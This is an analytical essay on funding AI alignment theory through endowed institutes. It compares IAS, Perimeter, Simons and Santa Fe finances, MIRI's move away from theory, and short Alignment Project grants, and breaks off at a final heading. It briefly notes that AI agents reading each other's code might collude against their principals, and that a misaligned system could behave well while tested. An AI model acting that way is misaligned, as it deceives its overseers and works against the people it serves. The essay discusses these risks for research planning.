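# Endowed theory institutes as possible homes for AI alignment theory

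## The argument for housing alignment theory in an endowed institute

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems do what people intend. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, describes the aim as getting powerful systems to "reliably act as we intend them to". *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), a philosophy paper, defines the problem for systems that act on their own as making sure that "artificial agents want what we want them to want". Many researchers study alignment by experimenting on existing models. Alignment theory is the conceptual and mathematical work on what it would take for advanced systems to do what people intend.

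Work on alignment theory can be slow, and mathematicians and physicists already have a few well-known places that make room for slow work. The usual examples are the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, the Perimeter Institute in Canada, the Simons Foundation in New York and the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico. Admirers credit several features of these places, starting with an endowment, which is capital that an institution invests and keeps, spending only part of the return each year. These examples led to the idea of an endowed institute for alignment theory, where people could think for years without having to deliver results on schedule.

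### What alignment theory consists of

In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) invites his fellow mathematicians to work on AI safety and sorts the work by branch of mathematics. Logic and game theory are relevant to when AI agents cooperate, and probability to what an agent is and what it believes. Algebra may help define what a learned concept is, and analysis and geometry may explain why training produces one algorithm when many would fit the same data.

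Much of this matters before training begins, when the builders of an AI system define the behaviour they want and choose a way to measure it. In Levine's example, a company wants its content recommender to benefit users but doesn't define "benefit" and instead measures the time people spend on the platform. Content that makes users angry or addicted then scores well, because it holds their attention.

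One example of finished alignment theory, proved without training a model, is a result about the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In one version, the players are programs that can read each other's source code. One such program, FairBot, cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Barász, Christiano and colleagues proved that two FairBots cooperate, and that (given a sound proof system) FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. The proof that two FairBots cooperate uses Löb's theorem, by which a formal system that can prove "if there is a proof of φ, then φ" can also prove φ. Here φ is the sentence "both FairBots cooperate". The system can prove that a proof of φ would lead both programs to cooperate,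 so by Löb's theorem it can prove φ, and the programs find that proof. The result could be good or bad for safety, as Levine points out, since AI agents that can read each other might also collude against the people they work for.

### Two questions that may take years

FairBot's inventors could start from a settled definition of cooperating in a game with two moves, but there is no equally settled account of what it means for a system to have a goal.

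*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) defines a goal-directed agent as one that prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal, as a chess program prefers winning to losing. This leaves "prefers" unexplained. Levine gives two more exact candidate definitions. In economics, an agent has a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible course of events, and it chooses the policy with the highest expected number. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences meet four consistency conditions behaves as if maximising the expected value of such a function. In theoretical neuroscience, a goal can be a probability distribution over the observations that the agent would like to receive. For example, a creature whose distribution puts nearly all its weight on a body temperature of 37°C finds being cold surprising, so it acts to stay warm, perhaps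 by putting on a coat.

Neither definition gives an engineer a way to find the goal of the system being tested. If a delivery drone sets a pizza down in the middle of a highway, its goal may have been to block traffic, or it may have been trying to reach the customer's door with a wrong map, and the behaviour is the same in both cases.

Theorists have solved part of this. If an observer already knows the agent's goal, its choices can reveal its beliefs. Take an agent that wants to cure patients and must choose between two treatments. Treatment A cures with probability *a* when some hidden factor is present and never otherwise; treatment B cures with probability *b* when the factor is absent and never otherwise. The experimenter makes the factor present with probability α, tells the agent so, and raises α from zero. A competent agent switches from B to A at the value α\* where the two are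 equally good:

α\* · *a* = (1 − α\*) · *b*, and so *a*/*b* = (1 − α\*)/α\*.

If the switch comes at α\* = 0.25, the agent treats A as three times as effective as B. Richens and Everitt proved a theorem that generalizes this method to a restricted class of decision problems. If an agent does well across a wide enough range of such interventions, its choices reveal an approximate causal model of its surroundings.

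The theorem takes the goal as an input, though, and the goal is what alignment researchers most want to find. Levine reports that goals and beliefs can't both be recovered from behaviour alone without further assumptions, because many pairings of the two fit the same behaviour. So somebody has to find assumptions that are strong enough to separate goals from beliefs and still true of real systems. A theorist could spend two years on a candidate, find a counterexample and have nothing to publish. Partial results like the one by Richens and Everitt do get published, but nobody can predict when the definition itself will be found.

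A related question is when good behaviour in training carries over to new situations. Levine imagines a tool for proving inequalities that passes its test only because the test examples, though withheld from training, reuse the training set's forms and substitutions. It fails when a mathematician brings it a different kind of problem. With agents, the goal as well as the skill can fail to carry over. Reinforcement learning, the main method for training AI agents, scores their actions with a numerical reward, but the trained agents often do not seek that reward, especially where the conditions of use differ from those of training. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) lists how training shapes an AI's goals among its open problems.

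More testing may not settle the matter. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) observes that a system with the wrong objective may still behave well because good behaviour serves that objective, so success on tasks becomes weaker evidence as systems grow more capable. The same paper describes present evidence of deliberate scheming by AI systems as limited and often anecdotal. Theorists would like a reason, known in advance, to expect good behaviour to last. Sequent, a nonprofit announced in 2026 to combine theory with experiment, hopes for guarantees that a given training procedure, with enough time and data, will reduce the chance of unsafe behaviour to a tolerable level. Theorists have proved such guarantees for some reinforcement-learning algorithms but not for any neural networks, the kind of system every leading AI company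 builds. Sequent's founders do not expect to prove them for neural networks. They aim to prove theorems that hold under certain assumptions about training, then move actual practice closer to those assumptions.

### Four institutions of four kinds

The places that people hold up as models for this sort of work differ more than their reputation suggests.

The Institute for Advanced Study is an endowed institute that Louis Bamberger and his sister Caroline founded in 1930 with a gift of $5 million. They founded it to carry out the plan of the education reformer Abraham Flexner, who became its first director. According to the Institute's *Mission & History*, Flexner announced a School of Mathematics in the autumn of 1932, with Oswald Veblen and Albert Einstein as its first professors. Today the Institute has four schools, covering mathematics, the natural sciences, social science and historical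 studies. According to a Science Philanthropy Alliance profile from around 2015, it had 28 permanent faculty, whose appointments have no end date before retirement, and about 200 visiting scholars a year, called Members. The Institute has no tuition income and relies on its endowment and gifts.

The Perimeter Institute, in Waterloo, Ontario, is a public-private centre for theoretical physics. Mike Lazaridis, co-founder of the company that made the BlackBerry phone, gave $100 million to establish it in 1999, according to the institute's *Perimeter timeline, 25th anniversary*, and the governments of Canada and Ontario began funding it in 2002. In 2024/25 it had 27 research faculty, 20 associate faculty shared with seven universities, and 397 visitors. It has an endowment, but the government agreements that help pay for its operations run for fixed terms, and its managers must seek to renew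 them.

The mathematician Jim Simons, who made his fortune with the hedge fund Renaissance Technologies, set up the Simons Foundation with Marilyn Simons in 1994. This private foundation makes grants, mainly in mathematics and the basic sciences. Since 2016 it has also run its own research at its Flatiron Institute, whose scientists apply computational methods to fields such as physics, biology and astronomy. The foundation has a staff of over 500, half of them scientists, according to its *About* page. It can therefore fund a theorist either as a grantee employed by a university or as its own employee.

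Gifts fund the Santa Fe Institute, along with fees from member companies and grants from government science agencies. Sabloff (2014), its president at the time, traces it to 1984, when George Cowan, David Pines, Murray Gell-Mann and others, many of them senior scientists from Los Alamos National Laboratory, wanted a place to study problems that fell between the established disciplines. Its field is complexity science, the study of systems such as economies, cities and epidemics, whose collective behaviour nobody can work out from the parts alone. About 30 professors and postdoctoral fellows are in residence at any one time, and the institute also has 110 external faculty at 86 other institutions and more than 1,500 visitors a year.

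### The argument in five premises

The case for an endowed institute of alignment theory needs five claims.

1. Some problems in alignment need long conceptual work, and nobody can show progress on that work to a schedule.
2. Companies, grants and universities supply too little of it.
3. In mathematics and physics, endowments, long posts and directors' discretion sustained work of this kind. (A director's discretion is the power of an institute's head to choose people, fields or projects without a competition or a committee's consent.)
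4. The same arrangements would sustain alignment theory.
5. There is enough time for the work to pay off.

Premise 5 is probably the most disputed. Timelines, meaning estimates of when AI systems will reach a given level of ability, vary a great deal, and short ones are a problem for anyone planning a permanent institution. Sequent's founders think that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, may arrive within a few years, and they discuss the challenge on a horizon of two or three. The older institutes took about that long to open. The Bambergers incorporated theirs in May 1930, and it had a faculty of five by the start of the 1933–34 academic year. Lazaridis gave his money in 1999, and research at Perimeter began in October 2001. A new institute built at that pace would open at about the end of Sequent's horizon. A defender can answer that the short timelines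 may be wrong, and that an institute would be useful if AI develops more slowly. That makes an endowment a reasonable bet for a donor who also funds quicker work, but it is a weak reason to put everything into one.

Premise 3 is also open to doubt, because it is a causal claim and the best-known evidence for it is a list of prizes. The Institute for Advanced Study counts 46 of the 64 Fields Medalists (winners of one of the highest honours in mathematics) among its past and present faculty and Members. That number is remarkable, but it includes people who only visited, and the Institute chooses its scholars for their ability, so part of the record must reflect good selection. Leaders and founders elsewhere share the underlying conviction. *Why PMs love to visit PI* (Dufour, 2025) quotes Lazaridis urging science policy to look past "the research that looks immediately promising", and Sabloff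 complained of a society that thinks in weeks, months and quarterly reports. Their beliefs don't show whether the money, the long posts or the director's freedom produced the results. The institutions also haven't all drawn the same lesson from these beliefs. The Simons Foundation holds that great advances come unexpectedly to people free to explore, but it also funds ten-year collaborations that it describes as goal-oriented.

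The argument does not strictly need premise 3, since the arrangements might help alignment theory even if they had done nothing for physics. But without premise 3, premise 4 would have little support, because it relies on a resemblance between the fields. That resemblance is only partial. A mathematician can check a proof and a physicist can often wait for an experiment, but a proposed definition of "goal" may go for some time without a proof or an experiment to test it.

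Premise 1 is easier to accept, at least in a modest form, because the two questions above have no due dates. But Sequent's founders reject the slow pace that usually goes with such questions. They plan to have 40 to 80 staff within two years, to pursue different lines of theory side by side so that a partial success in one fills a gap in another, and to hand much of the labour to AI systems. If that works, years of undisturbed thought by individuals will matter less than they did at Princeton in Einstein's time. The founders are not confident that automation will work in time, and they concede that today's systems are worse than the best human researchers at judging which theorems are worth proving.

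The same founders are firm about premise 2. They argue that safety research inside AI companies has narrowed to too few bets, most of them purely empirical, and that no large organisation devoted to alignment theory existed before theirs. They were raising money for that organisation when they wrote this, which is a reason to check their claims. Some grant money is available for alignment research across many disciplines. The Alignment Project, an international fund partly funded by the UK AI Security Institute, awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round, or roughly £450,000 each. Whether theory is still in short supply depends on who employs alignment theorists today and how long those employers let them work on a problem.

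## Where alignment theory is done now, and on what terms

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, was for years one of the best-known employers of alignment theorists. It has since given up most of its theoretical work, although it still had money when it did so. Its history is therefore a good starting point for asking what theorists lack.

### MIRI's turn away from theory

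Foundational theory was MIRI's top priority for about four years, judging by the history in its 2024 strategy update. MIRI reports that it spent roughly 2006 to 2012 building communities concerned with existential risk. It took up agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are and how they reason, in 2013, and moved its main effort to engineering-heavy research in 2017. The FairBot proof dates from the four years of theory, and several of its authors worked with MIRI. MIRI (2025), which is less detailed, describes technical research as the institute's main focus from 2000 to about 2022.

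The agent foundations team survived the change of 2017, but MIRI closed it in 2024. That year MIRI made policy and communications its top focus because these seemed the most promising way to serve its mission. It kept some alignment research, though much less than before. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Abram Demski (2024) wrote that he had been out of a job for a little over a month and had not yet found funding. The process that led to the closure had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year, and grant applications and a job search then took more.

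Lack of money doesn't explain the closure. Gifts in 2020 and 2021 had let MIRI go six years without a fundraiser (MIRI 2025). It expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025 and end the year with $10 million in reserve, and its median budget projection for 2026 was $8 million. Its December 2025 fundraiser raised $3.4 million, including $1.6 million in matching funds, against a target of $6 million. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports two later gifts: $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor. The expected reserve, the fundraiser and these gifts total about $26 million, enough for a little over three years at the projected budget.

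MIRI now has some of the financial security that people want for alignment theorists, but it spends most of its effort warning the public about the race to superintelligent AI. Its reserves freed its leaders from having to please donors every year, and they used that freedom to move away from theory. The trustees of an endowed institute could do the same unless its charter or contracts stopped them.

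### Smaller groups and company researchers

Several smaller groups work on parts of the subject. The Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano founded in 2021, looks for ways to explain a neural network's behaviour with arguments that fall short of proof. Timaeus applies singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that uses algebraic geometry, to how networks change during training. Simplex uses computational mechanics, a theory of prediction from physics, to study the structure a network builds as it learns to predict. CORAL, which Vanessa Kosoy leads, works on a mathematical theory of learning agents. Iliad runs conferences and other programmes for mathematically minded alignment researchers.

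Groups of this size tend to depend on repeated fundraising to keep operating. Two related organisations, which do conceptual work on advanced AI more broadly, have published how long their money lasts. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) estimates that its funds would run out in mid-December 2026 on its baseline budget. It asked donors for $2.4 million to reach June 2027 without expanding, or $3.9 million to expand as well. The Center on Long-Term Risk (2025) aims to hold 12 months of reserves and sought $400,000 to maintain that level while growing. A researcher at either organisation can plan about a year ahead with some confidence, but it may take longer than that to find out whether a definition of "goal" works.

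AI companies also employ people who prove theorems. Richens and Everitt, for example, were at Google DeepMind when they proved their theorem about agents' beliefs. So premise 2 has to mean that companies supply too little theory, or only the sort that fits their plans, rather than none at all. OpenAI has said something close to the second in explaining a grant to outside researchers. The grant went to the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) leads.

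### The Alignment Project

UK AISI launched the fund on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million, a large sum by the field's standards. *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, an article in the news outlet Transformer, estimated that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the area, spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. Open Philanthropy is also Transformer's main funder. The fund's first backers included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. By February 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft and an Australian government department had joined, and the total had reached £27 million, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

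More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI shortlisted 101, and the coalition funded 60, about one in thirteen of all applications. The funded projects come from eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

The grants are short. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) generally recommends projects of 6 to 24 months, or 4 to 6 months where UK AISI pays directly, though the shorter range isn't a strict limit. Funders normally pay monthly in arrears, after the grantee reports on milestones. A milestone is a result that the researcher promises by a set date, and further money or employment depends on it. If a project can't finish, the funders hold a review and may stop paying or ask for part of the money back, unless the grantee has valid reasons.

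The funders make the agreement with the researcher's employer. The lead researcher needs an employment contract that covers the whole project, which rules out most doctoral students, and the agreement ends if the researcher moves to another university. UK AISI's *How to apply* adds that the terms for projects UK AISI pays for aren't negotiable, while other funders in the coalition may set their own. At a webinar in August 2025, applicants complained that having to start within two weeks of the decision left no time to recruit anyone. These terms suit a professor who already has a salary and a team, but would not have suited Demski, who had lost the job that would have made him eligible.

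Applicants also have to say at the outset what they will produce and when. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allows 500 words for this. It also lists five criteria that every proposal must meet, including feasibility and "actionability", which means clear, tangible outputs and a way others might use them. When a project ends, UK AISI checks the final report against the outcomes agreed at the start.

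Suppose a theorist wants two years to look for assumptions that would separate an agent's goals from its beliefs. The longest recommended grant just covers that. She can't honestly promise to find the assumptions, because nobody knows whether they exist, but she can promise papers on special cases, which count as deliverables. If she finds in the ninth month that her whole approach fails, the best use of the remaining time may be to work out why, but her agreement will still list the papers on special cases. She would have to ask the funder to change the plan, and a sympathetic one might agree.

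UK AISI told applicants that it had no preference between theoretical and empirical studies, or between work with quick effects and work with long-term ones. It listed its research questions by discipline on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment researchers, roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical.

There is no published count of how many of the 60 awards are theoretical, and the line would be hard to draw. Eight projects have public descriptions that give some idea. UK AISI describes three:

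- Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and colleagues apply the economics of rules, incentives and information to AI systems, including the question of what a system should remember or forget.
- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford study a training method whose end result follows a known probability distribution, and will test it at scale.
- LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded, is building an AI system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them.

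*CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes four more projects, all supported by the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR). One uses game theory to seek guarantees for settings where many AI agents interact. Another uses statistical theory to study whether corrective training can be a trustworthy safeguard, and a third estimates the chance of failures too rare for ordinary testing to reveal. The last generates data from simulated physics, where researchers know the true underlying quantities, to test whether models learn them. *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (TSE, 2026), a notice from the Toulouse School of Economics, covers the eighth project, "Designing Human-AI Interactions: Misalignment, Robustness, and Trust", by the economists Alex Smolin and Piotr Dworczak.

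Judging by these descriptions, perhaps five of the eight projects are mainly theoretical. They can't be used to estimate the share among all 60, because the funders and employers chose which ones to publicise. They do show that the fund pays for theory and that theorists are willing to promise deliverables within two years, which counts against premise 1 as a claim about alignment theory in general. Most of the theoretical projects apply trusted tools from economics and statistics to AI, which makes them easier to plan. Several bear on whether good behaviour carries over to new conditions. None of the descriptions mentions the question of what it means for a system to have a goal, which is the kind of question for which premise 1 is most plausible.

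Funding after these grants is uncertain. In February 2026 UK AISI said that a second round would open in the summer. But UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now states that applications are closed and that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though UK AISI expects to run other academic grant programmes. A six-month project that began in early 2026 is already over, and a two-year one will end in early 2028.

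### Why OpenAI pays for work outside OpenAI

OpenAI gave the fund $7.5 million, or about £5.6 million. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* describes a division of labour in which the company's own researchers do the work that needs access to its most advanced models and a great deal of computing, with much of their effort going into methods that can keep pace as models improve. Outsiders can pursue "conceptual, theoretical, and blue-sky ideas" that may not fit any one organisation's plans.

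The company gives two reasons for paying them. The first is that AI companies have no particular advantage in many kinds of useful inquiry. The second is that progress towards AI that matches human abilities may depend on breakthroughs that change the alignment problem, and today's main methods may then fail to scale. If that happens, it will matter that other people have been working from different assumptions.

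OpenAI is hardly a neutral judge of this, because it builds and sells the systems and benefits if governments and charities share the cost of making them safe. In the same announcement, OpenAI defends iterative deployment, its practice of releasing gradually more capable systems while strengthening its safeguards. A critic could say that the grant makes the company look careful without slowing it down. OpenAI says its money doesn't influence which projects are selected, but the fund's rules let each backer score applications by its own criteria. This restraint is therefore OpenAI's choice, and a later donor might choose differently.

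Still, the insurance argument is good regardless of who makes it, and a company has no obvious motive to understate its own strengths in theoretical work. The announcement is decent evidence for part of premise 2, that at least one leading company concentrates its alignment work outside theory. It is weaker evidence that theory as a whole gets too little support, because OpenAI doesn't estimate how much theory the field needs. OpenAI also doesn't promise more funding when the current grants run out.

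### How far ahead theorists can plan

The table sets out the terms side by side. It includes the tenured professor, because many of the Alignment Project's grantees work at universities.

| Where the theorist works | Source of money | Length of commitment | Kind of post | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Gifts and grants | Reserves for about three years | Staff, few of them now theorists | MIRI's leaders |
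| Alignment Project grant (UK AISI) | Governments, companies, charities | Usually 6–24 months; 4–6 if UK AISI pays directly | Project run through an existing employer | Expert panel, then a selection board; each backer may also score |
| CIFAR award (Brooks) | CIFAR's Canadian AI safety programme | One year at $165,000, perhaps a second | Project led by a university researcher | The Alignment Project's process, with CIFAR as funder |
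| Forethought | Donations | To mid-December 2026 on the baseline budget | Staff | Its own managers |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | Donations | Target of 12 months' reserves | Staff | Its own managers |
| Tenured university post | University income | Usually until retirement | Professor | The department appoints; the professor picks the topic |

MIRI has multi-year reserves, but it intends to spend them, so they are not an endowment. Forethought and the Center on Long-Term Risk plan about a year at a time, and the Alignment Project's grantees have funding for up to two years. A theorist between jobs, as Demski was in 2024, has neither reserves nor a guaranteed period of funding.

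The tenured professor is the exception, and poses a problem for premise 2. Bergemann and Morris hold named chairs in economics. They already have the secure salary and free choice of problem that an endowed institute would offer, and they have chosen to spend some of their time on alignment. A donor could conclude that the cheapest way to get more long-term theory is to interest more people like them in alignment.

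That would help most where alignment overlaps with an established discipline. An economics department can judge a paper on incentives, but it would have more trouble judging a candidate whose best work is a new definition of agency. A young theorist who wants to specialise in such questions will therefore find it hard to get a permanent post. Research centres inside universities aren't reliably permanent either. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and its Global Priorities Institute have both closed. If there is a gap, it is widest for people early in their careers who work on questions outside every department's field, and they lack time more than anything else.

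### Two earlier proposals for an institute

In 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund with money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its founders, held a competition for project ideas. One entry, *Funding the AI alignment institute, a Manhattan project scale for AI alignment*, proposed an institute with hundreds or even thousands of researchers and engineers, and computing resources to rival those of the leading AI companies. Small teams would try new approaches, and the institute would link theory to experiments and policy. High pay and autonomy would draw leading researchers away from AI companies, and this might slow their riskier work. The site would be safe from global catastrophes, with good housing, food and healthcare nearby.

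A reader who liked the idea warned that the Manhattan Project was a poor comparison because it is so closely tied to offensive weapons. Money became the bigger obstacle when the Future Fund ended with the collapse of FTX in November 2022. In any case, the plan resembled a large industrial laboratory more than the Institute for Advanced Study, which doesn't need to outbid technology companies for engineers.

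The second proposal came in 2024, just after Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) closed. Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit that runs the discussion site LessWrong and a campus in Berkeley, asked who would want to join or fund a successor, which it nicknamed the "FHI of the West". The successor would give researchers money, practical support and good company for open-ended thinking about humanity's future, much of it about AI. Lightcone's head was fairly confident that he could raise the funds and run the place, but less sure that enough excellent researchers would come.

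Most of those who replied welcomed the aim but questioned the plan. One, who had spent time at FHI, thought it had depended heavily on the research taste of its director, Nick Bostrom, and advised first finding two or three people who could fill that role, and starting with workshops and visits of one to three months. A supporter answered that the Institute for Advanced Study and Bell Labs, the telephone company's research laboratory, had both done well without star researchers leading them. Others doubted that a Berkeley group could reproduce an Oxford culture, or asked whether open-ended thought made sense if advanced AI was less than ten years away. On the last point, Lightcone's head said he expected to take AI timelines into account. He wanted a new institute to work faster than FHI had, and to focus on blog posts and comments more than books.

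Another exchange concerned Constellation, a shared workplace for AI safety researchers in Berkeley. The former FHI visitor found that when somebody raised a strange new idea, people there went back to their own work sooner than at FHI. A researcher based at Constellation replied that this was mainly because most people there were employed to do something specific, whereas FHI had paid people to follow their own questions. Both men were giving impressions, and they never agreed on how much of the difference was due to culture. But if the Constellation researcher is even partly right, a building and a community aren't enough to produce open-ended theory, and somebody also has to pay for researchers' uncommitted time.

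Neither proposal specified an endowment or permanent posts. If Sequent's founders are right that theirs is the first large organisation for alignment theory, neither proposal led to one.

### Whether theory already gets the funding it has earned

A sceptic can accept all these facts and still reject premise 2. Perhaps alignment theory gets modest, short-term funding because its results so far deserve no more. The best evidence for this view is MIRI, which supported agent foundations for about a decade. Its leaders understood the work far better than most donors could, yet when they had unrestricted money they chose to spend it on something else. The finished results are also some way from practical use. The FairBot proof, for example, is about idealised programs, not the neural networks that companies sell. On this view, the funding rate of one application in thirteen reflects the same competition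 that everyone else faces.

Like Sequent's founders, Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist, gains by saying that the field lacks resources. He called alignment "one of the most urgent and under-resourced challenges of our time" in the UK government's announcement of the fund that his institute was launching. He was speaking of alignment as a whole, so his remark doesn't show that theory is more under-resourced than experiment.

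However, MIRI's decision supports the sceptic less than it seems to. Its leaders judged that policy and communications served their mission better than theory at that moment. An organisation alarmed by a race to superintelligent AI could make that choice while thinking well of theory, because theory is slow. A donor who expects more time, or who wants to prepare in case there is more, need not make the same choice.

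Paying for theory in proportion to its results also requires someone to recognise good results, and alignment theorists disagree about which results are good. Funders who must decide within two years will favour work that shows results by then, which is more likely to be game theory or statistics than an attempt to define a goal. Low funding for such attempts is therefore only weak evidence that they lack value. It isn't evidence that they are valuable either, so a donor who wants to pay for ten years of this work will have to rely on something other than the record so far.

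## How much independence an endowment buys

A donor who wants to fund ten years of alignment theory could make a grant every year or two, but the researchers would have to keep persuading the donor. They would have to do so only once if the donor gave enough capital at the start for the investment return to cover the work. People who admire the four institutions usually have this kind of endowment in mind, but none of the four fully covers its work this way, and the Santa Fe Institute is far from doing so.

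### From capital to a yearly budget

Each year the trustees of an endowed institute decide what share of its capital to pay out. This share is the spending rate. The yearly budget is the capital multiplied by the spending rate, so a founder can work out how much to give:

capital needed = yearly cost ÷ spending rate

At a rate of 5%, every dollar of yearly spending takes $20 of capital. At 4% it takes $25.

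Trustees who want the endowment to last have to limit the payout rate. If the investments return 7% in a typical year and the institute's costs rise by 3%, the trustees can pay out about 4% and reinvest the rest. The endowment then grows in line with costs and can pay for as many researchers in fifty years as it does now, which trustees call preserving its real value. If they pay out 6%, the institute will slowly shrink unless it receives new donations.

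The Institute for Advanced Study's *Financial Statements and Report of Independent Certified Public Accountants* show an endowment of $1,191 million at the end of June 2024. Over the next year it earned $88 million, a return of about 7.4%, and received $46 million in gifts. The Institute withdrew $61.9 million, leaving $1,263 million. The trustees had budgeted for a spending rate of 4.84%, but the actual rate was 5.12%. Without the new gifts, the endowment would have grown by only 2.2%. Operating expenses rose by 22% in the same year, and administration accounted for more than half of the increase. One year may be unusual, but no endowment could keep up for long with costs rising that fast.

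The $1.26 billion is spread over about 140 funds, and the trustees have more control over some than others. Donors have attached terms to $814.5 million, which accountants call donor-restricted. Typically the original gift must stay invested for good, and the income must go to a purpose the donor named. The other $448.2 million carries no donor's terms. The trustees have set aside $211.7 million of this for particular purposes, which makes it board-designated, but a later board can reverse that decision. The remaining $236.5 million, less than a fifth of the endowment, has no designated purpose.

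The difference between funds with and without donor restrictions matters when trustees need more money. The Institute drew $13.3 million more from its endowment in 2025 than in 2024, and nearly all of the increase came from the unrestricted funds. It drew $28.7 million from the restricted funds in both years. In 2025 it drew $33.2 million from the unrestricted funds, which was more than they earned.

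### What the four institutions live on

The Institute for Advanced Study comes closest to funding itself from its endowment, which covered $61.9 million, or two-thirds, of its $92.7 million in operating expenses. Gifts, $5.3 million in government grants, and income from housing and meals covered most of the rest.

Perimeter's accounts are quite different. Perimeter Institute (2025) reported investments of C$468.6 million at the end of March 2025, which would pay out C$22.7 million a year at the Princeton rate of 4.84%. In the year to July 2024 it spent C$36.0 million. Governments gave C$17.0 million of that, nearly half, and donations and research grants brought in C$5.7 million. Perimeter had to cover the remaining C$13.3 million from its investments, which earned C$56.8 million that year.

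According to Perimeter Institute's *Financials*, the federal government replaced a commitment of C$20 million over two years with one of C$34 million over five, cutting its annual support from C$10 million to C$6.8 million. Ontario kept paying C$12 million a year, but committed to only three years instead of the usual five. Perimeter drew more heavily on its endowment and kept its research at the same level. This is the clearest case in any of the accounts of an endowment protecting research from a funder's decision. It helped that the investments returned 14% that year, since the managers would have had a harder choice after a loss.

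The Santa Fe Institute has little capital relative to its costs. The tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Santa Fe Institute* show expenses of $16.7 million in 2023 and investment income of about $1.0 million. Revenue rose from $9.2 million in 2023 to $51.8 million in 2024, when 91% of it came from gifts. This rise probably overstates the change in the institute's finances, because American accounting rules generally count a firm pledge as revenue in the year the donor makes it, even if the money arrives over several years. Still, revenue fell short of expenses in five of the twelve years from 2013 to 2024. The institute had net assets of $84.4 million at the end of 2024. Even if it could invest all of that, a rate of 4.84% would yield $4.1 million, about a quarter of the year's costs.

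The Simons Foundation has far more capital than the others and spends a larger share of it. According to its 2024 tax filing, *Return of Private Foundation*, it held $4.48 billion in assets and paid out $481.6 million for charitable purposes, including $272.0 million in grants. The total payout was 10.7% of its assets, more than twice the Princeton rate. Some of the money went to grants promised in earlier years, but the $365.0 million in expenses it recorded for 2024 still comes to 8.1% of its assets.

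For years, new gifts helped pay for spending on this scale. The filings in ProPublica's *Simons Foundation Inc* show contributions of about $954 million between 2012 and 2019, almost nothing in 2020 and nothing from 2021 to 2023. Net assets fell from $4.38 billion at the end of 2021 to $3.67 billion two years later, then rose slightly in 2024. The Simons Foundation (2024) called itself "an in-perpetuity foundation" in its obituary of Jim Simons, but to remain one it will need excellent returns, more gifts or a smaller budget.

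The table applies the formula to all four, using the Princeton rate throughout.

| Institution | Yearly spending | Capital it has | Capital needed at 4.84% | What makes up the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Advanced Study | $92.7m (to June 2025) | $1.26bn | $1.91bn | Mainly gifts |
| Perimeter Institute | C$36.0m (to July 2024) | C$469m | C$745m | Mainly governments |
| Santa Fe Institute | $17.0m (2024) | $84m at most | $351m | Mainly gifts |
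| Simons Foundation | $481.6m (2024) | $4.48bn | $9.95bn | A higher spending rate |

### What thirty theorists would cost

Suppose a new institute employs 30 alignment theorists at a full cost of $500,000 each, which has to cover pay, benefits, offices, administrators and visitors. It needs $15 million a year, and the formula gives:

$15 million ÷ 0.0484 ≈ $310 million

The $500,000 is an assumption, but spending at older institutes suggests that it is about right. The Santa Fe Institute had about 30 professors and postdoctoral fellows in residence in 2014 and spent $12.2 million that year, or roughly $400,000 per researcher in 2014 dollars. The School of Mathematics at the Institute for Advanced Study cost $14.7 million in the year to June 2025, and central administration for the whole Institute cost another $29 million. Alignment theorists could cost more than mathematicians if AI companies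 are bidding for them. At $700,000 each, 30 of them would need an endowment of $434 million. Even at $500,000 each, a cautious board that paid out only 4% a year would need $375 million. These figures exclude the cost of a building.

Recent gifts to AI safety are much smaller. The $10 million that Dustin Moskovitz gave MIRI would, as an endowment, pay out $484,000 a year, not quite enough for one theorist. The £27 million (about $36 million) behind the Alignment Project's first round would support three. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns and makes grants on the risks of advanced AI, received $45.2 million in contributions in 2025, so the endowment would take nearly seven years of contributions at that rate. The institute gave away $26.7 million that year, spent most of the rest on its own programmes, and ended with net assets of $4.3 million.

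Universities sometimes receive gifts of the necessary size. The Simonses gave Stony Brook University $500 million in unrestricted funds, roughly doubling its endowment, according to Inside Philanthropy's *Jim Simons Gave Billions for Basic Science*. The same sum would support 48 alignment theorists. A very rich donor could therefore give $310 million, but a gift of that size would be unusual even in fields with a longer record of results.

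The donor would also give up a lot of near-term research. A spend-down fund, which uses up its capital by a chosen date, could pay for 60 theorists for ten years with the same $310 million, even if the unspent money earned nothing. An endowment is worth this loss only if the later decades of research matter, or if its permanence attracts people who wouldn't join an institute that lasted only ten years.

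### Who keeps influence over an endowed institute

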